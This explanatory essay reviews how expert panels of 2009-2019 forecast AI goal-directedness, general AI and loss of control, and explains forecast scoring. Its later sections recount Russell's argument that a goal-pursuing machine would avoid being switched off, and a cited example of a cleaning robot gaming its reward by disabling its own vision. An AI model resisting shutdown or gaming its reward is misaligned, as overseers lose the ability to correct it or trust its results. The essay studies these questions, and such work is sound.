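# How well expert panels of the 2010s forecast AI agency and goal-directedness

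## Expert panels, AI agents and the scoring of forecasts

In 2016, seventeen experts on artificial intelligence (AI) and its social effects wrote that nobody had built a machine with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" or was likely to do so in the near future. The claim appears in the executive summary of *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), a report from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). AI100 is a Stanford University project that assembles a new panel roughly every five years and plans to continue for at least a century. Its first panel studied how AI might change life in a typical North American city by 2030, and made the claim about goals in passing to support a broader assurance that AI posed no imminent threat to humankind. Several other panels advised governments and the public on machines with goals of their own between 2009 and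 2019.

People outside the field heard the assurance. In *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018), Barbara Grosz, who chaired the committee that oversees AI100, and Peter Stone, who chaired the panel, listed coverage of the report in the New York Times and on the BBC. They also credited the report with helping to shape workshops that the White House science office sponsored. Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who designed AI100, copied the sentence about goals into a slide deck, *100 year study on AI* (2016), as a reply to fears of a "Rise of the Machines".

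AI100's founders also invited a check of its predictions. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, listed how well people had predicted AI's past advances among the project's topics. In the preface to the 2016 report, the overseeing committee wrote that it hoped the report would be useful for "both its failures and successes" in prediction. The third AI100 panel has now published its report. According to Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, its main points include that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging" and that few people predicted, even five years ago, where AI would be today. Neither is a score of the 2016 report's predictions, and the second is about predictions from around 2021.

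### How a consensus panel works

A consensus panel is a group of experts who issue one agreed text. An institution chooses the members and gives them a charge (the questions they must answer). The members then argue, draft and revise until they are all willing to sign the text.

The best-known expert-panel process in the United States belongs to the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which produce 200 to 300 reports a year. The National Academies' *Our Study Process* sets out the steps. Staff and the sponsor first agree on a "statement of task". Staff then collect nominations, choose members for expertise and a balance of views, and screen them for conflicts of interest. The committee gathers evidence mostly in open meetings but deliberates in private. Outside experts, anonymous to the committee, review the draft, and every member signs off on the final version. A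 member who still disagrees may publish a dissent. According to the National Academies' *Optimizing the Process for Establishing the Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2017), the published report records the committee's "evidence-based consensus". Under the National Academies' *principles and practices that guide our work*, staff do not rewrite or remove old reports when the science changes, so readers can still check the original text.

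AI100 worked faster and with a simpler process. Its overseeing committee had expected several years to prepare but shortened the schedule when public interest in AI took off. The committee and Stone recruited people from universities and companies, along with scholars of law, policy and economics. The panel's task was to identify possible advances over fifteen years and their effects on city life, excluding military uses. The panel brainstormed online, drafted its sections in a full-day session in February 2016, revised them repeatedly, and met in July to agree on the main messages. Grosz and Stone report that the panel deliberately gave little weight to positions it considered excessively optimistic or pessimistic.

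Panel members can agree on a sentence while disagreeing about the probability it describes. Suppose twelve of seventeen members give an event a 2% chance and the other five give it 30%. The average is about 10%, and all seventeen can honestly sign the words "not likely". A reader cannot tell this panel from one in which everybody thought 10%, or everybody thought 1%. The AI100 panel attached no number to its sentence about goals, so readers cannot tell whether its members disagreed, or by how much.

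### Surveys, markets and tournaments

Survey researchers avoid that loss because they report answers without asking respondents to agree. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Among other things, they asked how likely respondents thought high-level machine intelligence was to arrive within a given period. Such estimates also show when expert opinion changes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a survey published in 2018 with a median arrival date of 2061 and another from 2023 with a median of 2047. The same review warns about framing effects (the wording of the question shifts the answer), selection bias in who replies, and anchoring on the first number people see.

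Some methods fall between the survey and the panel. In a Delphi exercise, experts answer anonymously, receive feedback on the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. This moves them towards a consensus without a meeting that the most senior person can dominate. Other researchers survey the same people repeatedly and keep the individual answers. Despite its name, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a repeated survey of this kind and doesn't seek a consensus. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* introduces the project, which collects forecasts from more than 330 experts and 60 "superforecasters", people with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting contests.

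In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays one dollar sells for 30 cents, the traders as a group are treating the event as roughly 30% likely, and anyone who thinks the true chance is 50% has a reason to buy. In a prediction poll, each participant instead states a probability and receives an accuracy score once the outcome is known. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports an experiment that compared the two methods, with more than 2,400 people and 261 events. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll answers. But polls of people working in teams were more accurate than the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with good records, and corrected for over- and underconfidence.

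A forecasting tournament is a contest on such questions. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes one that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011. Five research programmes competed on more than 200 questions about matters such as the price of Brent crude oil and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. The winning programme's best method gave the correct outcome a probability above 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts.

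A consensus panel's main job is to give advice, and it can consider matters that nobody yet knows how to turn into a yes-or-no question, so it would be unfair to fault it for not being a forecasting tournament. But when a panel writes that something is not likely in the near future, it is making a forecast, and a government that relies on the panel's advice also relies on that forecast.

### Agents, general AI and loss of control

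An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions to reach a goal, with little step-by-step human direction. If someone wants to be in Lyon by noon on Friday for under 80 euros, a plain chatbot replies with advice on trains, while an agent opens the railway's website, compares departures, fills in the form and pays. If the cheap fare sells out before it finishes booking, the agent looks for another route without asking.

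The traveller supplied that goal, and the agent stops once it has the ticket. The AI100 panel did not define "self-sustaining", but the phrase suggests a goal that a system keeps pursuing without a person renewing it. Theorists also disagree about what it takes for a machine to have a goal. So the existence of agents does not by itself refute the 2016 sentence.

Arguments about dangerous machines often conflate generality, goals and loss of human control. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. A chess program has something like a goal, checkmate, but it is not general because it can do nothing else. One can also imagine a general system with no apparent goal, which answers any question as well as a specialist does and then sits idle until the next one. Loss of control means that people can no longer stop or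 correct a system. The ticket-buying agent pursues a goal, but its user can stop it by closing the window. A computer worm can spread beyond its author's control without having general intelligence.

The three are related. A machine pursuing some outcome will usually fail to reach it if somebody switches it off, so a capable enough machine has a reason to avoid being switched off, and broader abilities give it more ways to do so. This argument is why people who worry about control care about goals. But each step in it can fail separately, and a panel may be right about one claim and wrong about another.

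The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) panel did treat goals, generality and harm as separate matters, at least in writing. Besides the sentence about goals, the panel wrote that none of the approaches it had considered suggested a "general purpose" AI currently existed, and, elsewhere, that near-term systems were not likely to choose on their own to harm people. Horvitz had also listed loss of control as a separate topic. When Grosz and Stone called general-purpose AI "science fiction" in 2018, they were making a claim about breadth, and gave the example that driving a car and folding laundry call for very different algorithms. A system that can do both would count against that claim but would not affect the one about goals.

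### How to score a forecast

Forecasters often begin with similar cases from the past. In a set of slides, Tetlock, in *How much better can we get*, uses company mergers: if 55% of mergers fail to meet expectations, a sensible forecaster starts at 55% and then adjusts for the merger at hand. The set of past cases is the reference class, for instance 200 earlier mergers. The base rate is how often the event happened within it; if 110 of the 200 failed, the base rate is 55%. Choosing the class takes judgement. Had the forecaster looked only at 40 mergers between airlines, 30 of which failed, the starting point would have been 75%. (The counts are invented.)

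Scoring a forecast requires resolution criteria, the written conditions that settle whether it came true, such as "the merger has failed if the combined company's audited profit in 2020 is at least 10% below the two firms' joint profit in 2016". Without them, a forecaster who seems to be wrong can claim that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually, two defences that Tetlock and colleagues call classic. Vague wording also makes a forecast hard to prove wrong because, as they point out, "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on context.

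The usual measure of a single forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave a merger a 60% chance of failing scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if it fails and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it succeeds. Lower scores are better. Complete confidence in the right answer scores 0, complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

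Because the score squares the difference between forecast and outcome, forecasters get the best expected score by announcing the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but announces *q*. The expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Only the first term depends on the announcement, and it is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Exaggerating to look bold or moving towards 50% to look prudent therefore makes the expected score worse.

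Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 mergers a 60% chance of failing, about 60 should fail. Good calibration does not require much insight. If 55% of mergers fail, someone who gives every merger a 55% chance of failing is perfectly calibrated, even with no idea which ones will fail. Their average Brier score is 0.2475, barely better than the 0.25 they would get by answering 50% every time.

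A single forecast can have a Brier score, but calibration can be judged only over many forecasts. In a Scientific American article about prediction polls, researchers took the example of a person who gave Hillary Clinton a 70% chance of winning the 2016 US presidential election. Clinton lost, so that forecast scores 0.49, much worse than the 0.25 of a person who said 50%. The 70% may still have been a good estimate, since events with a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten. But if someone gives a 10% chance to each of twenty unrelated events and six of them happen, that person is probably poorly calibrated, because a well-calibrated forecaster would see six or more in only about one in ninety such sets.

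The panels of the 2010s left no long record of forecasts about machine goals. If five panels each give the same event a 10% chance and it happens, they have all missed, but on only one event. A single outcome can still favour one forecaster over another. If another forecaster had given that event a 40% chance, the outcome would be four times as probable on that forecaster's view as on the panels'. This comparison requires only a probability from each side, not a long record.

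## What the panels said about machine goals and loss of control, 2009 to 2019

Public anxiety about runaway machines helped prompt the first of these panels. In 2008 Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, commissioned a study of the field's long-term effects. In its published charge, AAAI asked the panel to make predictions and respond to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences". Members discussed the questions by email and phone for several months, then met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. The two chairs wrote an interim report, which came out that August.

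Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. The panel was equally sceptical about large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems and about a "coming singularity", the technological transformation that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had forecast. The chairs gave no date or probability, and referred only to the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes".

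The chairs also gave very little argument for the panel's scepticism. The panel wanted scientists to explain to the public why they felt comfortable about these outcomes, but the chairs gave only a partial explanation, in comparing their meeting with the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA. The biologists of 1975 had faced a sudden new power to modify genes, whereas AI had progressed gracefully, and its own researchers openly called the pace "somewhat disappointing". That pace was a reason to think nothing dramatic was close in 2009. It has much less bearing on whether an intelligence explosion would ever happen, which the panel also doubted.

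Some members also wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" and to work out how likely its different versions were. So the panel was sceptical of an idea that some of its members considered too poorly defined to assess. The members probably disagreed more than the interim report shows. In his 2016 slides, Horvitz listed "differences" over the rise of superintelligence among the AAAI panel's findings, along with advice to be ready for a jump in the competence of machine learning. Neither point is in the interim report. Machine learning had made such a jump by 2016, so hindsight may have given the second point more prominence than it had in 2009.

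The panel was more specific about misuse. Horvitz and Selman wrote that future viruses and worms might use machine learning and reasoning to study people and organisations over long periods, then take damaging actions in secret. They knew of no case so far, and recommended starting work on defences before one appeared. Such software would work through many steps towards a distant objective, although a person would have chosen that objective. The subgroup on shorter-term challenges discussed this danger, while another subgroup dealt with loss of control. The interim report does not discuss whether malicious software that plans and learns might be hard to stop.

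### The AI100 panel on goals and intent

The decade's best-known claim about machine goals came from the 2016 panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which wrote that no machine had "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" and that none was likely to be built in the near future. Only the second part is a forecast, and its hedges, "likely" and "near future", give no probability or date. The panel also hedged in the previous sentence, where it denied only that AI was an "imminent" threat.

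The panel used "near future" in more than one way. In its chapter on transport, it expected sensing algorithms to outperform people at driving "in the near future", and a few sentences later it cited a prediction that self-driving cars would be widely adopted by 2020, which would make the near future about four years. But in the executive summary, the sentence after the one about goals begins with "Instead" and describes the useful applications likely to emerge by 2030. That contrast makes most sense if the panel meant that machines with their own goals were unlikely over the same fourteen years.

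The word "intent" adds a second condition, so a machine that pursued a goal for years without intent would not contradict the panel's statement as written. The panel returned to intent in discussing US criminal law, which gives great weight to *mens rea*, the intending mind. It expected AI applications to do things that would be crimes if a person did them, and courts to struggle over whom to hold responsible. It did not say how to tell whether a machine had intent of its own.

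The executive summary offers no argument for the forecast about goals, but the panel's general picture of AI suggests one. The panel found no general-purpose AI and wrote that each application needed "years of focused research and a careful, unique construction". If specialists have to build every system for one job, a machine with lasting aims of its own is unlikely to appear unexpectedly. This argument supports a forecast about breadth better than one about goals, because careful construction does not prevent builders from deliberately giving a single-purpose system a long-term goal.

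A military advisory report published four months later shows how easily readers could equate long-term goals with general intelligence, which the AI100 panel had not done. The report came from JASON, a group of scientists that studies technical questions for the US government, after the Defense Department asked it to explain recent advances in AI. *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) defines artificial general intelligence as machines with human-like general intelligence, "capable of sustaining long-term goals and intent". It then quotes the AI100 panel's sentence as evidence that general AI was not on the way. Under this definition, a narrow system with long-term goals would fall outside the discussion. JASON's agreement also adds little independent support, because JASON relied partly on the AI100 panel's conclusion.

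The AI100 panel's most sweeping claim was that, unlike in films, no race of superhuman robots was "on the horizon or probably even possible". "On the horizon" is vague about timing, and the stronger claim that such robots are probably impossible has no time limit at all. That stronger claim is also hard to reconcile with the panel's own account of intelligence, which held that a human brain differs from a pocket calculator in scale, speed, autonomy and generality, but not in kind. If these are all differences of degree, it is unclear what would stop engineers from exceeding the human level on each. The panel accepted that machines could surpass people at single tasks. It expected cars to become better drivers than people, and said computers could already beat people at some narrowly defined kinds of image recognition. Perhaps by "race" the panel meant only the robot armies seen in films.

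The panel was more careful about harm. Like the AAAI panel in 2009, it paired a warning about misuse with a reassurance, saying that near-term systems were unlikely to choose on their own to harm people. A car that kills a pedestrian by mistake or a system that does damage as a side effect of its task would not count against this claim. The panel expected harm of that sort, and wrote that AI might behave in ways its designers did not expect and that courts might then leave the victim to bear the cost because nobody could have foreseen the injury.

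### Action without goals of its own

The same AI100 panel expected AI to do much more in the world, and thought reinforcement learning would help carry it into "executing actions in the real world". In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from a reward signal which sequences of them earn more reward. For decades the method had achieved little in practice because it did not scale to complicated problems. The panel thought deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data, had given it a "shot in the arm". Its example was AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that had just beaten a human champion at the board game Go. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo on records of human play, then had it improve by playing against itself many times.

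A system trained this way chooses actions for their effect on a reward, which is close to what people ordinarily mean by pursuing a goal. The panel did not mention the method when it made its claim about goals. Its members may have thought the connection too weak, since AlphaGo has no goal after the game ends and people chose its reward. But the panel had described a way of building systems that act to bring about outcomes, and had said it was becoming more prominent.

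The panel also described trends in the opposite direction. Planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions to reach a stated goal, had been central in the 1970s and 1980s but was getting less attention, partly because it relied on assumptions that real applications seldom satisfy. The panel expected some older approaches to return once practitioners recognised the "inevitable limitations" of systems that learn everything from data. A reader in 2016 had some reason to think that long-horizon planning would need a revival before it could matter much.

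The panel made bold forecasts about self-driving vehicles. It wrote that "autonomous transportation will soon be commonplace" and that, once the hardware was safe enough, the change might come suddenly enough to surprise the public. It expected city-dwellers to own fewer cars and live further from work. By 2030, it said, the typical North American city would probably also have self-driving trucks, flying vehicles and personal robots. The panel was therefore forecasting a great deal of autonomy in the sense of operating without a driver, though passengers would still choose the destination.

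The panel expected progress in general to be gradual, without "sudden, unexpected jumps in the techniques themselves", but allowed that small improvements in techniques, computing power or data could occasionally produce "game-changing applications". This exception makes the forecast difficult to test, because a dramatic new application counts against it only if the technique behind it was also a sudden jump.

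The panel used firmer wording on employment, calling it "highly unlikely" that AI would replace all human jobs within a single generation. If it chose its words consistently, it was more confident in this forecast than in the one about goals, where it said only that the outcome was not likely.

The study excluded military uses, but the sentence about goals covers all machines, including kinds the panel had not studied.

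### General AI and the twenty-year forecast

The White House published its own assessment, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, in October 2016, a month after the AI100 report. A subcommittee of government officials had prepared it after five public workshops and a call for comments that drew 161 responses. The president's science adviser and the US chief technology officer wrote in the covering letter that it was "very unlikely" that machines would show broad, human-level intelligence within 20 years. This forecast, which runs to October 2036, is the only one about advanced AI in these reports with a time limit stated in years.

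The main text, which is less exact, reports that private-sector experts agreed general AI was "at least decades" away, and that the council shared their view. The council reasoned that researchers had made little progress over many decades in extending narrow systems into general ones, that no clear path existed, and that the field had a long history of excessive optimism. It also warned against inferring broad ability from success at one task.

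Some of the council's own evidence fits poorly with "very unlikely". A footnote gives the range of expert opinion on the arrival of general AI as 2030 to centuries away, so at least some experts expected it well within the 20 years. The council also cited the survey by Müller and Bostrom, in which half of the AI researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50% or more. A person who thinks an event has an even chance of happening by 2040 will rarely think it very unlikely by 2036. The council fairly described such predictions as highly uncertain, but the same was true of its own. It also cited a review which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips.

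The National Science and Technology Council did do something that the other panels did not, and asked researchers what signs would show that general AI was getting closer. They gave three types of answer:

- A single system might succeed at broader and less structured tasks. The council's example was a robot as capable as a person at the full range of routine housecleaning.
- One method might come to handle problems that had previously needed several different methods.
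- Researchers might solve a specific technical problem, most often transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to others. A model trained to translate English into Spanish might then learn much faster to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

These milestones are much easier to check than "near future", but they are not full resolution criteria, since nobody said how much faster or how many methods. The council recommended that officials track such milestones and report on them regularly.

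On loss of control, the council described the fear that superintelligent machines might escape human understanding and cause human extinction. It replied that it was far from certain that an intelligence explosion was likely "or even possible", and that machine intelligence might just as plausibly keep rising gradually after passing the human level. The council added that almost the same policies made sense in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified.

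The council did not forecast whether machines would have goals of their own, but it did discuss how a machine might go wrong while pursuing a goal that people had given it. Its example came from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues on problems in AI safety. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own vision or cover the mess with something opaque. It might also knock over a vase to clean faster. These failures do not require general intelligence, and the council reported that researchers were making only slow progress on such problems. Of the panels' discussions of control, this one is the closest to a working engineer's problem, and the council kept it separate from its passage on superintelligence.

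By the end of the decade, it had become standard to say that general AI was decades away. In January 2019 the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) told members of Congress that experts generally agreed general AI was "many decades" away. The service, a research office for Congress, was summarising expert opinion, not convening a panel. Its phrase is stronger than the White House's "at least decades", and it leaves out the experts who had expected general AI by 2030 or 2040.

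### Autonomy in military systems

The Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US defense secretary independent advice, looked at the systems that the AI100 panel had left out. According to a covering memo to the board's *The Role of Autonomy in Department of Defense (DoD) Systems* (2012), the value of autonomous systems lies in extending and complementing what people can do, not in directly replacing them. The board's next study, *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), went further. Its co-chairs wrote that autonomy had reached a "tipping point" in value, and the board urged the department to adopt it faster.

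The board's definition of autonomy included goals. It called a machine automated if it followed fixed rules without deviation. An autonomous machine had to be able to "independently compose and select among different courses of action to accomplish goals", using its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation. People would still delegate the decision and set the boundaries, and the board said that no machine or person was autonomous in the strict sense.

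The board also sorted future capabilities by when they might arrive. It judged that machines would likely be able to generate and discard options, and to learn by doing and by watching, in the "near term". It listed "goal definition", along with judgement, intuition and empathy, among the capabilities that "may be available long term". The board gave no years for either period and did not explain goal definition, which could mean breaking an assigned mission into smaller goals or the very different ability to decide what the mission should be. Even so, this was the only panel to list setting goals among the capabilities machines might acquire.

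Much of what the board had in mind was software. It used "autonomy at rest" for systems that act only in the virtual world, such as planning programs, and "autonomy in motion" for robots and vehicles. It invited readers to imagine, for example, a system that would look for signs of weapons proliferation and decide for itself which databases to search, and another that would run a rapid exchange of cyberattacks and defences, finding and exploiting unknown security flaws as it went. The board thought that valuable systems of limited scope could be built without solving general intelligence, so it expected capable, goal-pursuing software without needing to predict general AI. It noted that the department's unmanned systems were then mostly under remote control and that progress towards autonomy had been slow.

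Seven months later, JASON gave the same department a quite different assessment. It considered an unmanned fighter-sized aircraft that could land on a carrier, an uncrewed ship built to track submarines, and a South Korean robot sentry that could demand a password and shoot a person who got it wrong. JASON wrote that these systems were "not even a small step" towards autonomy in the sense of general AI, which it described as the ability to set independent goals or intent. It said they could only follow a set of rules, possibly a complex one.

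Part of this disagreement is about words. JASON's prosaic autonomy is not far from what the board had called automation, and the board's autonomy, choosing a course of action to reach an assigned goal, falls somewhere between JASON's two senses. But the two also differed in substance. The board treated goal-setting as the far end of a range of abilities that engineers were already working along, while JASON saw a gap that progress on existing systems would do nothing to close. JASON argued that general AI was a small research area with little success to show, and that the deep learning boom might affect it "only modestly". It also observed that people had long thought Go required something like general intelligence, and that deep learning had now exceeded human performance at it, but it did not take this as a sign that the boom might reach further than expected.

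Despite its greater expectations, the board did not study loss of control very closely. The Federation of American Scientists' *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"* points out that the board did not consider catastrophic failures of autonomous technology in depth. The board did ask that operators or other machines be able to tell readily whether a system was working reliably and within its competence, and to act if it was not.

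### The claims, numbered

Only the AI100 panel made a direct forecast about machines with lasting goals of their own. JASON repeated that forecast as a claim about general AI. The Defense Science Board expected more autonomy than any other panel did, but it placed goal-setting in the long term without giving a date. The AAAI panel addressed an intelligence explosion and loss of control, and the White House report's forecast covered only general AI. The table lists shortened versions of fourteen of the panels' claims, with the time frames the panels gave.

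| No. | Panel | Year | Claim | Time frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AAAI panel, in Horvitz and Selman | 2009 | Overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion | None |
| 2 | AAAI panel, in Horvitz and Selman | 2009 | Overall scepticism about large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems | None |
| 3 | AAAI panel, in Horvitz and Selman | 2009 | Malicious software might learn about its targets over long periods and act in secret | "One day" |
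| 4 | AI100 | 2016 | No machine with self-sustaining long-term goals and intent exists | Present |
| 5 | AI100 | 2016 | Such machines are not likely to be developed | "Near future" |
| 6 | AI100 | 2016 | No superhuman robots are coming, and they are probably not possible | "On the horizon" for the first part; none for the second |
| 7 | AI100 | 2016 | AI systems are not likely to choose on their own to harm people | "Near-term" |
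| 8 | AI100 | 2016 | No general-purpose AI exists, and each application takes years of special work | Present |
| 9 | AI100 | 2016 | Reinforcement learning will help AI move into real-world action | None |
| 10 | AI100 | 2016 | Self-driving transport will be commonplace | "Soon" |
| 11 | AI100 | 2016 | Advances will come gradually, without sudden jumps in technique | None |
| 12 | National Science and Technology Council | 2016 | Broad, human-level machine intelligence is very unlikely | 20 years, to October 2036 |
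| 13 | Defense Science Board | 2016 | Machines may become able to define goals | "Long term" |
| 14 | JASON | 2017 | Existing military autonomy is not even a small step towards machines that set their own goals | Present |

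## Three verdicts on the panels

Nobody appears to have published scores for these fourteen claims, or even for just the AI100 sentence about goals. AI100 itself has come closest. When planning its second report, for 2021, it asked the new panel to reflect on the first and indicate what had changed, and the panel annotated the 2016 report. *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (Littman, Ajunwa et al., 2021) says the annotations show views on social and ethical questions shifting, as seen in how the two reports use words such as "bias", "privacy" and "safety". This is useful history, but a panel can record a change of emphasis without checking whether an earlier forecast came true.

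Writing by critics, panel members and forecasting researchers supports three verdicts: that the panels failed, that they were right or nearly so, and that their claims were too vague to be judged right or wrong. Few of these writers were writing about the forecast on machine goals. Stuart Russell criticised the AI100 panel directly, but in 2019, before today's agents existed. The panels' defenders are mainly people with broader reasons to doubt dramatic claims about AI. The third verdict applies Philip Tetlock's general argument against vague forecasts.

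### Reassurance without an argument

Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, used his book *Human Compatible* (2019) to criticize the panel's statement that a race of superhuman robots was probably not even possible. As far as he knew, this was the first time serious AI researchers had publicly denied that human-level or superhuman AI was possible, and they were doing so during a period of rapid progress. He compared them to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. The panel had offered no evidence, and Russell doubted that any could exist, since it would have to show that no arrangement of atoms could outperform a brain.

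Russell also guessed at the panel's motives. He thought its members might want to escape what he calls the gorilla problem, the worry that people might fare under smarter machines as gorillas have fared under people. He also suspected tribalism, in which they defended the field against anything that felt like an attack. Russell read the panel's words broadly, since "race of superhuman robots" may have meant only the armies in films. But his complaint about missing evidence applies equally to the forecast about goals, for which the panel gave no argument either.

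The book's argument about switching machines off bears more directly on goals. Russell illustrates it with a robot sent to fetch coffee. Nobody told the robot to protect itself, but it can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off. If Russell is right, the AI100 panel reassured the public about the wrong thing. A machine without any aims of its own could be dangerous if a person gave it a badly chosen aim and it was good at pursuing it.

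Russell also took little comfort in the threat being far off. He argued that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to start work on a solution. When to start worrying depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the threat will arrive. So even if the panel was right that machines with lasting goals were not close, it could have been wrong to treat this as a reason for calm.

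*Being Human in the Age of Intelligent Machines*, a 2016 HuffPost essay on the AI100 report, summed up the panel's main message as "don't be afraid!" The essayist complained that the panel assured readers on every page that whatever they had read or seen about AI was probably wrong, and that it said nothing about how thinking machines might change people's understanding of themselves. But the essayist did not dispute the forecasts, and recommended the report as perhaps the best source on what AI was likely to accomplish in the near future. The essay is evidence that the report's calm tone annoyed people at the time, but not that the essayist had foreseen anything the panel missed.

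AI100's later panels give reason to doubt how well its first one handled risks. In 2021 Littman and colleagues wrote that many concerns and harms were "no longer hypothetical". ActuIA, a French publication on AI, quoted a speaker from the Schwartz Reisman Institute in Toronto, who said that the earlier report had "only briefly addressed risks and challenges". The speaker's institute had ties to AI100. Its director sat on the 2021 panel and its associate director on AI100's standing committee, according to the institute's *New report from AI100 Study Panel examines biggest promises*.

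However, most of the harms that worried the 2021 panel did not involve machines with goals. When Brown University (2021) announced the report, it gave algorithmic discrimination and the use of AI for deliberate deception as examples. A biased lending program has no long-term aims, and when someone uses AI to deceive, the intent belongs to that person. The first panel may have paid too little attention to such harms, but that does not make its forecast about goals wrong.

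The 2021 panel still counted building machines that work independently for long periods among the field's unsolved problems. Its chapter *SQ3. What are the most inspiring open grand challenge problems?* includes a test that Barbara Grosz proposed in 2012. To pass, a computer would have to work in a team over the long term, in uncertain and changing conditions, without its human teammates noticing that it was not human. The chapter also describes the "AI Scientist" challenge, which aims to build, by 2050, systems that make major discoveries and "strategic choices about research goals". A third challenge was to win a gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, and AI models reached gold-medal scores in 2025.

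The third panel reported in November 2026, under the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, quotes Wooldridge as saying that since 2021 powerful general-purpose AI tools had "gone from being a point of speculation to an everyday reality". In 2018 Grosz and Stone had called general-purpose AI science fiction, describing it as a capability that could go into any device to make it more intelligent. Companies now put the same language models into phones, cars and office software, which comes close to that description. This is the clearest miss in the first panel's picture of AI, though it concerns only how broadly AI can be used.

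The third panel went further than the second on harm. According to Smith, it named cybersecurity as one of the main fields in which people may abuse AI, and also as one where powerful systems could themselves do real damage. The 2016 panel had already warned about abuse.

The third panel looked back mainly at forecasts from 2021. According to a talk announcement, Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), Wooldridge would close by asking why the field's own insiders had underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go. The transformer is the neural-network design behind today's language models, and scaling means giving a model more data and computing power. In an interview on the German news site hpd, *„KI ist zu einer prägenden Kraft unserer Welt geworden“*, panel member Iyad Rahwan said that the 2021 report had been very positive about rapid progress but had failed to foresee the "ChatGPT moment".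 Since a panel missed that a year before it happened, the first panel's failure to foresee it in 2016 is more forgivable, though its confidence is harder to excuse.

Someone who thinks the panels failed can combine all this with Russell's argument. The AI100 panel studied the years to 2030 and told the public that machines with long-term goals were not likely soon. With four years left, companies sell agents that plan and act for hours towards a goal, and the panel's successors say that risks described in science fiction are emerging. The panel's 2016 report gave no reasons that would have helped a reader judge whether a correct forecast came from knowledge or luck. Even if the forecast holds on a strict reading of "self-sustaining", that would not show that the panel was justified in reassuring the public.

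### Goals that people set

Defenders of the panel can begin with its wording. Today's agents get their goals from users and developers, and an agent that works for three days usually does so because someone gave it a job that long. No machine fitting the description had appeared by 2020, when the four-year reading of "near future" ended, and the longer reading runs until 2030, so that period is not over.

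Grosz and Stone's 2018 article is the nearest thing to an official reply, since it addresses questions that readers had put to them. They presented the report as a sober consensus of people central to the field, and hoped it would replace ideas from novels and films with realistic ones. They also thought excessive fear was harmful, and listed among their takeaways that badly informed regulation could stifle innovation, which would be a "tragic mistake". A panel that believed this had a reason to correct exaggerated fears, even at some risk of sounding complacent.

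Their most durable point is a warning against assuming that a machine with one human skill also has the related ones. The same caution applies to agents. When a person books a train to Lyon, we can infer that they want to get there, but we can't infer from the same steps that an agent wants anything. Their explanation of why the assumption misleads, that AI applications rely on specialised methods for each domain, has aged badly because a single language model now does many jobs that once needed separate systems.

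Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who sat on the 2016 panel, has defended a more sceptical view than the panel's. In a 2014 blog post he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. He argued that people who did worry were confusing real advances in one part of AI with the enormous task of building "sentient volitional intelligence". On 1 January 2018 he published a list of predictions about driverless cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to score them every New Year's Day until 2050. He predicted that each event would happen no earlier than a given year, by a given year, or not in his lifetime, which he counted as ending in 2050.

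Several of these predictions come close to addressing machine goals. Brooks predicted that an AI system with an "ongoing existence" at the level of a mouse would arrive no earlier than 2030. He explained that for every AI system of the time, each day was a repeat of the last. He expected a robot that seemed as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog no earlier than 2048, and did not expect a robot with any real idea of its own existence in his lifetime. Nobody has built a machine that clearly meets any of these descriptions. Agents that keep notes from one day to the next make the mouse prediction harder to judge than it was in 2018, since no benchmark measures whether a system has reached a mouse's level.

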